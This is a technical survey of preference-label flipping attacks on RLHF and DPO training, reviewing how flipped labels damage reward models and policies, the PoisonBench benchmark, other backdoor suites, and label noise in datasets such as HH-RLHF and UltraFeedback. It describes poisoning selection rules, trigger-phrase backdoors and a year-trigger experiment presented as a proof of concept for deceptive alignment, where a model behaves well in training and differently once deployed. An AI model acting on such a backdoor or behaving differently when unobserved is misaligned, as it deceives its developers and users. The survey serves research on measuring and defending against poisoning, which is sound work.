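# Benchmarking preference-label flipping attacks on RLHF and DPO training

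## How preference labels train a model and what a flipped label does

Preference-label flipping is an attack on the data that developers use to tune language models. In one stage of tuning, the model learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better. An attacker who swaps some of these marks can change what the model learns without writing any text. The attack is a form of data poisoning, which means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants.

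A pre-trained model has learned to continue text, but not necessarily to answer questions well. Developers first train it to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They then train it on comparisons, since people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one themselves. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For example, the prompt "How do I keep basil fresh?" might come with the answers "Trim the stems and stand the bunch in a glass of water" and "Basil belongs to the mint family." The second answer is true but doesn't help, so an annotator marks the first as chosen.

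Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. Each ranking is split into every possible pair of answers, so a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Machines now do much of this work. For the open model OLMo 3, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 pairs ordered by a fixed heuristic and another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 picked the winner. The training calculation is the same whether people or machines label the pairs.

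### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. Nobody gives it target numbers. It has only the marks to learn from, and the bridge between marks and numbers is an old statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser), the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ is

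$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model so that the marks in the dataset become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

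The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would not change it. Raw scores from two separately trained reward models, such as a clean one and a poisoned one, therefore have no common zero point, and comparing them directly means little.

### Two routes to a policy

The purpose of a reward model is to help train the policy, the language model that writes the answers. Developers use preference pairs to train a policy in one of two ways.

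In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model takes over from the annotators. The policy writes fresh answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy toward answers that score well. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

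The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy tends to drift into nonsense that scores well. This stage uses no preference labels, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for PPO had none. A flipped label can therefore affect the policy only through the reward model's scores on answers that the annotators never saw. The same is true of simpler substitutes for PPO. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the policy on it.

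Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective above has an exact solution,

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

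$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences between answers to one prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss in which the policy itself stands where the reward model stood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r = \beta \log\big(\pi / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

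The implicit reward $\hat r(x,y)$ is beta times the log ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. It is high if the policy is more likely to write the answer than the reference model is.

Beta has the same role here as in PPO, though it is less visible. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, an implicit reward gap of 2 requires the log ratios to differby 20, so the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one must grow by a factor of nearly half a billion. Small changes to the probability of each word piece can produce a factor this large, because an answer's probability is the product of perhaps hundreds of them. A lower beta requires a larger change for the same gap, and so lets the policy move further from its reference. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, found that a lower beta also leaves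 the model more open to poisoning. Experiments with identical flips but different betas therefore test different conditions.

DPO is now routine. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as the stage after SFT for two Japanese models, and OLMo 3 runs SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can verify. In one pipeline in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), PPO follows DPO and uses the DPO model as the reference for its KL penalty. Flipped labels in the DPO data would then affect the reference model used in PPO.

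### What a flip changes

A label flip turns the record $(x, y_w, y_l)$ into $(x, y_l, y_w)$. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) define an attack in which the attacker chooses at most $K$ of the $N$ pairs and flips their labels. The prompts, the answers and the size of the dataset don't change. $K$ is the flip budget, and the procedure for choosing the pairs is the selection rule.

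Suppose a reward model already handles the basil pair well, with a gap of 2 between the useful answer and the useless one.

| | Correct label | Flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label under the model | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Loss | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Slope of the loss as the gap widens | −0.12 | +0.88 |

The loss goes up by exactly the size of the gap, here 2, and that holds for any pair. The last row matters more for training. A negative slope means that widening the gap lowers the loss, so the correct label still pulls the two rewards apart, though weakly, because the model has little left to learn from this pair. The flipped label reverses the direction and pulls more than seven times as hard. (The two slopes always differ by exactly 1, a regularity that Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, turn into a method for choosing flips.)

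The same thing happens in DPO, but with a delay. At the first training step, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward gap is zero and the loss is 0.69 whether or not a label is flipped. Correct and flipped pairs have equal weight in the gradient and push the policy in opposite directions. As the policy learns the majority pattern, its implicit rewards rank the flipped pairs opposite to their labels, and DPO's gradient gives such pairs the most weight. This weighting helps the model correct its mistakes, but it also increases the influence of flipped labels.

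If ten annotators label the same pair and one of them lies, the total loss is lowest at a gap of $\log 9$, about 2.2, and the model still ranks the answers correctly, with 90 percent confidence. More than half of the labels would have to be false to reverse the order. Real datasets are less protected, since a pair may have only one person's label, and a model applies what it learns from one pair to similar pairs. Correct labels may outweigh a few hundred flips scattered over a large dataset, but not the same number concentrated on one kind of prompt.

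### Near relatives of the flip

Annotators also make honest mistakes, and they often disagree on ordinary questions of quality. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. No one can tell from a single row whether a wrong label is a mistake or an attack. The difference lies in which rows are mislabeled, because mistakes occur where annotators lack attention or expertise, while an attacker picks the rows that serve a purpose. A training method built to withstand random noise therefore may not withstand an attack.

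A triggered flip adds a fixed phrase to the prompt as well as swapping the labels. The model then learns the bad preference only for prompts that contain the phrase, and behaves normally otherwise. Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied this form in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. It requires the attacker to control the prompt as well as the label, and how realistic that is depends on how the data is collected. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider the most realistic adversary to be an annotator who can set only the label. But in the Anthropic dataset that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, the same annotator wrote each prompt and ranked its two answers, so adding a phrase would have been easy. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, flipped only pairs whose prompts already contained a common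 question word. The result behaves like a triggered attack, but it counts here as plain flipping with a particular selection rule because they changed no text.

Other attackers add pairs or rewrite them. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a language model write answers that praised or disparaged a chosen company or group, then added 3,500 pairs built around these answers to a set of 349,000. Choosing the text a model trains on gives an attacker much more power than choosing between two existing answers, and adding pairs also enlarges the dataset. One percent of added pairs is therefore not equivalent to one percent of flipped pairs. Attacks can also succeed when the labels are correct. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), Jian and Yang made only imperceptible changes to the training images of vision-language models, leaving all text and labels intact, and reached success rates of up to 98 percent with 2 percent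 poisoned data.

### Who could flip labels

An annotator is the most obvious potential attacker. If InstructGPT's 40 contractors had shared the work equally, each would have set 2.5 percent of the labels, which is more than some published attacks need. However, many attacks choose which labels to flip by ranking the entire dataset, and a lone annotator sees only the pairs they are assigned. Kusaka and colleagues describe their attacker as an annotator but give that attacker access to the full labelled dataset.

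Someone who supplies data does have that access. Human labels are expensive, so developers reuse public preference sets. Whoever publishes or re-uploads one can edit it, but has no say in how others train on it. A training platform has both the data and the training code. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) consider a tampered version of an open-source RLHF library that scans a customer's pairs for a topic and swaps the labels on some or all of the matches. They test it with hate speech as the topic and report attack rates from 25 to 100 percent of the matching pairs, not of the customer's whole dataset. An attack rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of these it refers to. An attacker who controls the training code could change more than labels, but would probably flip labels because that is harder to notice than altered code.

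Ordinary users are the last group. OpenAI disclosed in a post, *Expanding on sycophancy*, that a faulty ChatGPT update of April 2025 had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who chooses prompts and votes on the model's answers but cannot write them. They showed that a few hundred such interactions could teach a 7-billion-parameter model false facts under both DPO and KTO, a related method that learns from single votes instead of pairs.

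A dishonest voter or annotator submits a false label from the start, so there is no correct label to flip. Experimenters simulate this by swapping labels in a published dataset. They treat the published label as the honest one, which is an assumption about the dataset as well as the attacker.

### Damage to the reward and damage to the policy

Preference labels train an explicit or implicit reward that shapes the policy, but in experiments, flipped labels have damaged the reward without changing the policy to the same degree. Rando and Tramèr added a trigger phrase to 0.5 percent of the pairs and flipped their labels, which cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75 to 44 percent when the phrase was present. They needed to poison about 5 percent of the pairs to carry the behaviour through PPO into the policy. A similar gap appears in DPO, which has no separate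 reward model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested its method, *BenchDoor*, by training two models using DPO with 10 percent of the pairs poisoned. Both models then preferred the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but on new prompts one produced the attacker's kind of answer 30 percent of the time and the other 7 percent.

The policy can also change substantially when the reward model's measured accuracy barely falls. After Wang and colleagues flipped 5 percent of their pairs to favour long answers, the reward model's accuracy on safety fell by one percentage point, but the policy wrote longer answers than its clean counterpart on 73 percent of prompts. The flips had changed how the reward model scored length, which safety accuracy does not measure. A flip between two nearly identical answers may harm neither reward nor policy. Flips can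 therefore damage the reward, the policy, both or neither, so a test of such attacks has to measure each separately.

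## What existing poisoning benchmarks test

The closest thing to a shared test for flipped preference labels is *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. It trained 22 models on preference data poisoned in eight ways and scored them all with the same formulas. The models have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. Four of the attacks flip labels and the other four rewrite answers. A model that resists one kind may be very vulnerable to the other.

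### Two attacks under one name

The rewriting attack, content injection, is meant to make a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini revise the chosen answer to mention the subject, and they added a short trigger phrase to the prompt. They did this to about 4,800 of the 160,800 training pairs (3 percent) in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Rando and Tramèr also poisoned. The revised answer is still labeled as chosen, so this attack does not flip labels.

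The other attack, alignment deterioration, is a triggered flip. It uses UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings of each answer for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The attacker picks one of these qualities, swaps the labels on 5 percent of the pairs (3,098 of 61,966) and adds the trigger to those pairs' prompts.

Fu and colleagues rejected random flips as too easy to spot. They wanted pairs whose answers are about equally good overall but far apart on the target quality $d$. With $r_d$ for the rating on that quality and $r$ for the overall rating, their selection rule amounts to flipping the pairs with the highest

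$$r_d(y_w) - r_d(y_l) - \big|r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big|.$$

In one flipped pair, both answers have an overall rating of 15, but the original winner scores 5 for helpfulness and the original loser scores 1. Someone checking only the overall ratings would see nothing wrong with the swapped label.

The paper's appendix prints the first two terms in the opposite order. That version, if applied to the original labels, would pick pairs whose rejected answer is already better on the target quality, and swapping those would improve the data. The published averages fit the version above, because the answers now marked rejected in the poisoned pairs have slightly higher overall ratings, as originally preferred answers should. The difference is probably just a change of notation, but anyone rebuilding the dataset from the appendix formula could get the attack backwards. A record of which pairs were flipped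 would show which order was used.

The flips also affect answer length, not just the target quality. In the helpfulness attack, the newly preferred answers average 163 words and the newly rejected ones 230, so the model is also trained toward shorter answers. In the truthfulness attack, the newly preferred answers are about 50 words longer than the newly rejected ones.

### How PoisonBench keeps score

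Each attack gets two scores, both relative to a clean model trained in the same way on unpoisoned data. For content injection, $f$ is how often the target subject turns up in the model's answers:

$$\mathrm{AS} = f_{\text{trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \mathrm{SS} = 1 - \big|f_{\text{no trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}\big|.$$

AS stands for attack success and SS for stealthiness. For alignment deterioration, a public reward model named ArmoRM serves as the clean scoring model and grades the answers on the target quality:

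$$\mathrm{AS} = r_{\text{clean}} - r_{\text{trigger}}, \qquad \mathrm{SS} = 1 - \big|r_{\text{no trigger}} - r_{\text{clean}}\big|.$$

The results appear multiplied by 100. The clean version of Llama-3-8b, for instance, scores 63.7 for helpfulness. The helpfulness attack has an AS of 48.0, so the score falls to about 16 when the trigger is present. Its SS is 99.3, so the score changes by less than a point without the trigger.

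In content injection, an AS of 48 is therefore a rise of 48 percentage points in how often a word appears, while in alignment deterioration it is a loss of 48 points on a quality scale. The stealthiness score (SS) covers only the quality under attack, so a helpfulness attack that ruined the model's honesty on ordinary prompts could still get a perfect SS. Fu and colleagues did look for side damage from content injection, and found that some attacked models became much less helpful. Qwen-1.5-14b's answers beat the dataset's chosen answers on helpfulness 58 percent of the time after clean training, but 26 percent after the Trump attack.

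### What the results say about flips

The AS of content injection, averaged over the four subjects, ranged from 0.7 on Yi-1.5-9b, the most resistant model, to 82 on Qwen-1.5-14b, the most vulnerable. Label flips had a narrower range, from 13 to 33 averaged over the four qualities. Yi-1.5-9b was almost immune to injection but lost 49 points of helpfulness to flips, so resistance to injection evidently does little to predict resistance to flips.

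Flips aimed at helpfulness lowered the models' scores by 21 to 58 points, while flips aimed at honesty never lowered them by more than 12. This gap can't be due to milder honesty flips, because the flipped honesty pairs differed more on honesty (2.3 rating points on average) than the flipped helpfulness pairs did on helpfulness (1.9).

Fu and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably safer. In their Qwen-2.5 results, dividing the helpfulness loss from label flips by each model's clean score gives between 75 and 82 percent for all five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with little trend. The raw loss grows from 36 points at 0.5 billion to 53 at 14 billion, mostly because the larger models start from higher clean scores. A benchmark that reports only the raw loss will therefore tend to make good models look fragile.

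The best-known result concerns the share of poisoned data, and it comes from content injection alone. Varying the share $r$ from 0.01 to 5 percent, Fu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the subject's frequency. For Tesla on Llama-3-8b the fit is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41,$$

so each additional percentage point of poisoned pairs multiplies the frequency by about four. They take this to mean that even a little poison can change behaviour dramatically. The curve suggests otherwise at the low end: poisoning half a percent of the pairs only doubles a frequency that starts at 0.06 percent. The line must also fail at the high end, where a frequency cannot pass 1. For Trump on the same model it already predicts an impossible value at 3 percent. There is no matching curve for label flips, and no reason to assume that theirs has the same shape.

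### Triggers and training methods

The score for a triggered attack depends partly on the trigger, which can matter more than the choice of model. With the same subject, budget and training, the AS for content injection on Llama-3-8b ranged from 5 to 97 across eight triggers. Phrases unrelated to the surrounding text tended to work best.

Fu and colleagues also tested triggers that the model had never seen. They added a year to every training prompt, using two earlier years for clean pairs and two later years for poisoned pairs. Llama-3-8b scored about 63 for helpfulness on the clean years and 27 on the poisoned ones. It scored 28 and 32 on the next two years, which were not in the training data. They call this a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently once deployed. A simpler explanation is that the model learned a numerical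 cut-off. Rewording an ordinary trigger phrase weakened the attack much more. Across six paraphrases, the helpfulness loss fell from 48 points to between 2 and 19.

Most of the benchmark uses DPO, but one experiment tests the alignment deterioration attack on HH-RLHF with four alternatives, all on Llama-2-7b. The average AS was 30.0 for DPO and 22.7 for IPO, which pulls each reward gap toward a fixed target instead of widening it without limit. The other three scored between 27.6 and 28.6. One of them, rDPO, corrects its loss for an assumed rate of random label errors, but this barely helped. Without the trigger, the IPO model's helpfulness differed from the clean model's by 21 points, compared with 12 points for DPO. The attack was much less stealthy on HH-RLHF than on UltraFeedback.

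### What PoisonBench leaves out

Every poisoned pair in PoisonBench contains a trigger, so the benchmark has no results for plain flips. A triggered flip affects the model's behavior on prompts containing the trigger phrase, and the training data has no correct labels for those prompts to counteract it. Plain flips are counteracted by the correct labels on similar prompts, so flipping 5 percent of pairs without a trigger would probably have less effect than the benchmark's 5 percent. The stealthiness score would also be meaningless for plain flips, because without a trigger there is no second condition to compare.

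The benchmark also tests only one selection rule at one budget. It has no run that flips 3,098 random pairs or the 3,098 pairs a rival method would choose, so its results can't show how much of the damage comes from which pairs were flipped and how much from the number of flips.

The third gap is that the tables never report a poisoned model's reward accuracy, explicit or implicit, on held-out pairs. DPO and its four alternatives train no separate reward model, and Fu and colleagues do not test PPO. ArmoRM grades the finished model's answers, so the scores measure only harm to the policy. When an attack on honesty has almost no effect, readers cannot tell whether the model failed to learn the flipped preference or learned it without its answers changing.

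Two smaller omissions make the experiments harder to repeat. The published training settings include the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs but not beta, which affects how vulnerable DPO is. The rejected answer in each UltraFeedback pair is also drawn at random from several candidates, so the flips can't be reconstructed from the selection rule without the random draws or the finished dataset, which the researchers promise to release.

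### General backdoor suites

Broader benchmarks don't fill these gaps. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests eight attacks in more than 200 experiments. None of the attacks flips a preference label. Five use supervised fine-tuning on altered answers, and the rest edit the model's weights, steer its internal activations or plant false reasoning steps in the prompt.

The suite does show why compliance rates after an attack should be compared with those before it. After its simplest data-poisoning attack, both Llama-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with about 90 percent of harmful requests. Before the attack, with the same trigger in the prompt, the Llama model complied with 16 percent and the Mistral model with 83 percent, so the attack greatly increased the Llama model's compliance but barely changed the Mistral model's.

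*ELBA-Bench* (2025) covers backdoors that attackers plant through parameter-efficient fine-tuning or without fine-tuning. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks without triggers, as a benchmark for plain label flips would also have to. Its attacker adds ten written examples to a supervised fine-tuning set of 1,000 so that the model inserts a chosen name, place, animal or year into its stories and poems. The benchmark systematically varies the attack, testing 16 versions on each model, and their success rates differ widely. On Qwen-3-8B, the average was 47 percent and the highest was 92 percent. A label-flipping benchmark that uses only one rule for choosing which labels to flip could underestimate a model's vulnerability just as badly.

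Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no benchmark devoted to preference-label flips, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest work is on defense. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares methods for cleaning preference data. Because nobody knows which labels in a real dataset are wrong, it evaluates each method by the model trained on the cleaned data, and suggests that partly verified labels would allow a direct test. A published record of flips would partly fill this gap by identifying labels that were deliberately reversed, but it would not identify errors already in the dataset.

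### Why the published percentages cannot be ranked

There is no common benchmark for label flips, so each study uses its own test. The table gives the setups of the main tests. In the last row, SHP is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and a log-linear policy is a simplified model that learns one weight for each feature in a fixed list.

| Study | Data | Models | Training | Trigger | Flip budget | Measure of success |
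|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 22 models, 0.5B to 32B | DPO | Yes | 5% of all pairs | Fall in one quality score |
| Rando and Tramèr | HH-RLHF | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Reward model, then PPO | Yes | 0.5% of pairs and up | Reward accuracy; harmful answers |
| Wang and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF | LLaMA 7B | Reward model, then PPO | No | 5% of pairs | Longer answers |
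| Pathmanathan and colleagues | HH-RLHF | Mistral, Llama 2 and Gemma, 7B | DPO | Both | 0.5% of pairs and up | Harmful answers |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning* | HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | Llama 3 8B; Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | DPO; reward model, then PPO | Yes | 0.5% to 5% of pairs, often with poisoned SFT data | Share of harmful requests answered |
| Entezami and Naseh | Preference data containing hate speech | DistilBERT and GPT-2 as reward models | Reward model, then PPO | No | 25% to 100% of pairs on the topic | Reward accuracy; tuned model's answers |
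| Yang and colleagues | SHP, HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback | Mainly log-linear policies | DPO | No | At most K pairs | Distance from the clean policy |

The differences in poisoning budget are enough to prevent ranking these results. Three percent of HH-RLHF is more pairs than 5 percent of UltraFeedback. Entezami and Naseh's percentages count only the pairs on the attacked topic, and flipping all of those pairs lowered the DistilBERT reward model's accuracy only from 66 to 59 percent.

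Kusaka and colleagues fix the reward that the attacker wants and look for the fewest flips that produce it, the reverse of the usual approach. They show that existing attacks can often reach the same reward with fewer flips. The number of flips reported for an attack may therefore be well above the number needed.

The measures of attack success are just as hard to compare. There is no common scale for a 48-point fall in helpfulness, a longer answer and a reply to a harmful request. Yang and colleagues measure how far a policy trained on attacked data is from its clean counterpart, but a policy can move far without becoming harmful.

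The training method can determine whether an attack succeeds, even with the data and measure held fixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning* tested triggered flips from the same dataset in both DPO and RLHF with PPO. With clean SFT data, flipping 2 percent of the pairs made a DPO-trained Qwen3 model answer every harmful test request that contained the trigger. Flipping 5 percent of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect on the policy after PPO.

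## The preference datasets and the errors they already contain

Every test of label flips starts from a dataset whose labels the experimenters treat as correct. To compare two attacks fairly, researchers need the same pairs with the same labels, and a licence that lets them share copies. To test an attack on a single quality such as honesty, they need ratings of that quality, or they can't tell which flips would damage it. They also have to set some pairs aside for testing, and they should know roughly how many labels were wrong before the attack. None of the five datasets below meets all these conditions.

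### Five candidates

| Dataset | Size | Who labelled it | Qualities scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 pairs | Crowdworkers | No, one judgement per pair |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 166,800 preferences | People and AI jointly | Helpfulness, harmlessness |
| UltraFeedback, binarized | 63,966 pairs | GPT-4 | Helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness, instruction-following |
| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | 355,456 samples | Reddit users, by voting | No |
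| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | Paid annotators, three to five per pair | No |

The sizes of HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback are the combined totals of the training and test sets that Fu and colleagues used. The SHP count comes from a survey of label noise in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

HH-RLHF is the dataset that published attacks use most. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected it. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two answers at each turn and picked one. Anthropic vetted the workers on the quality of their writing, not their choices. At one stage roughly 20 workers had produced about 80 percent of the data, an average of 4 percent of the labels each, which is close to the 5 percent that several published attacks flip.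 The workers didn't check facts, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

About a quarter of the pairs in HH-RLHF concern harmlessness. For these pairs, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, but the published dataset lists the less harmful answer as chosen. Rebuilding the dataset from the workers' raw choices without reversing the harmlessness choices would therefore flip about a quarter of the labels.

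PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, is better suited to attacks on safety. Over 28 annotators, working with AI, judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), so an attacker can flip one label and leave the other alone. Because the harmlessness pairs train a cost model, which scores harm, the "winner" of such a pair is the more harmful answer.

The main difficulty with PKU-SafeRLHF is that several versions share the name. The dataset's own paper counts 166,800 entries, while *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) describes 83,400 and Pan and colleagues count 118,251 samples. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) used a version with "30K" in its name, and *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses one with 10,000. Flipping 5% of the labels in "PKU-SafeRLHF"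 could therefore mean from 500 to 8,340 flips, depending on the version. The *RLHFPoison* attack of 2023 must have used an early release, since the current one includes answers from models built on Llama 3, which came out in 2024.

UltraFeedback is the natural choice for attacks on one quality because it has four separate ratings for each answer. Researchers binarize it by turning the several rated answers to each prompt into one pair. They take the answer with the highest overall score as chosen and draw the rejected one from the rest, but they don't all use the same overall score. Pan and colleagues use a score from 1 to 10 that comes with the dataset, while Fu and colleagues have pairs with overall scores of 15, so theirs is probably the sum of the four ratings. The two scales can rank the same answers differently, so two binarized copies may label the same pair in opposite ways before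 any attack.

GPT-4 also makes mistakes as a judge. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that it scores 86 percent on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, and tends to prefer its own answers. UltraFeedback's chosen answers average 222 words and its rejected answers 169, so even random flips push the model toward shorter answers. In HH-RLHF the difference is only three words.

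SHP is the weakest candidate. It consists of pairs of Reddit comments labeled by votes, which measure how popular a comment was with one forum's readers, not any particular quality. Shen and colleagues excluded all Reddit-derived data because of terms-of-service restrictions, and a benchmark that publishes altered copies would face the same restrictions. SHP is useful mainly for repeating earlier experiments that used it.

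HelpSteer3-Preference, from Nvidia, has the most carefully collected labels and a licence that permits sharing. Annotators rated each pair on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction. Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, but they calculated it after discarding the outliers. Over 6,400 people took part, so each rated only a few dozen pairs on average.

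Under this procedure, if one of three annotators lies, the pair usually drops out or becomes a tie, and its label hardly ever reverses. A flipped label in HelpSteer3 therefore represents someone editing the finished file rather than a dishonest annotator. The dataset's creators also filtered out unsafe prompts and answers, so it can't be used to test attacks on safety.

### How many labels are wrong

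*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with one another 72 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found 77 percent agreement among labellers who had produced none of the training data.

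How often annotators agree depends partly on what they are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), a project related to PKU-SafeRLHF, crowdworkers agreed on 69 percent of helpfulness judgements and 67 percent of safety judgements, but on only 62 percent when they had to weigh both in a single judgement.

A simple model turns agreement into an error rate. Suppose every pair has a right answer and two annotators make independent mistakes, each at rate $e$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

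$$(1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

Agreement of 73 percent then implies an error rate of 16 percent. The 63 percent agreement in HH-RLHF implies a worker error rate of about 25 percent if the researchers erred as often as the workers, and 37 percent if the researchers were always right.

Some preference pairs have no right answer. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too long. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which trained experts and outside annotators judged 209 pairs and could declare a tie. The two groups agreed on 70 percent of the pairs and chose opposite winners on 4.5 percent. On the remaining quarter, one group chose a winner and the other declared a tie. When a dataset forces a choice, many such pairs get effectively random labels, and flipping those labels does little harm.

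Automatic estimates are even harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. It flagged 1.4 percent of PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.1 percent of UltraFeedback, 39 percent of HH-RLHF and 48 percent of SHP as suspect, but these errors are unconfirmed. The HH-RLHF count of 321,600 samples is exactly twice the number of training pairs, which suggests that the program examined answers one at a time. A good answer may lose only because the other answer was better, and a program that never compares the two could easily flag it. This would inflate the figures for datasets that have only comparisons. Consistent with this, the datasets with low figures have a separate rating for each answer.

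### What random errors do to training

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, put the share of wrong labels in preference data at 20 to 40 percent. Researchers still quote this range, including Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, which proposes a training method that tolerates label errors. For human labels, Gao and colleagues cite only one source, a study of the MT-Bench questions with error rates of 19 to 37 percent. Their other figures describe AI judges and reward models.

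Their experiment avoided the problem of unknown errors by creating the labels from scratch. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A language model with 770 million parameters wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs by the reward model's scores, added errors at a chosen rate and trained the small model on them with DPO. They then measured its win rate, which is how often the reward model preferred the small model's answers to those from before DPO. They did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for HH-RLHF dialogues.

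Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of error:

- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise makes mistakes likelier when two answers are close in quality. The better answer wins with probability $\sigma\big((r(y_w)-r(y_l))/\gamma\big)$, and a larger $\gamma$ means more mistakes. This imitates a person who is unsure.
- Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each answer's score before comparing the two, which imitates an inaccurate reward model.

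All three did about the same harm at the same error rate. Below 30 percent, each additional 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, while above 40 percent, 10 more points lowered it by 20 to 30. Training still improved the model at a 45 percent error rate but made it worse at 50 percent.

Some of this follows from the loss function. With one lying annotator in ten, the loss was lowest at a reward gap of 2.2. If a share $\eta$ of the labels on clear-cut pairs is wrong at random, the best gap is

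$$\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

The gap shrinks to 0.85 at 30 percent error, 0.41 at 40 percent and zero at 50 percent. The model can still rank the answers correctly until the gap is so small that chance variation in the data outweighs it.

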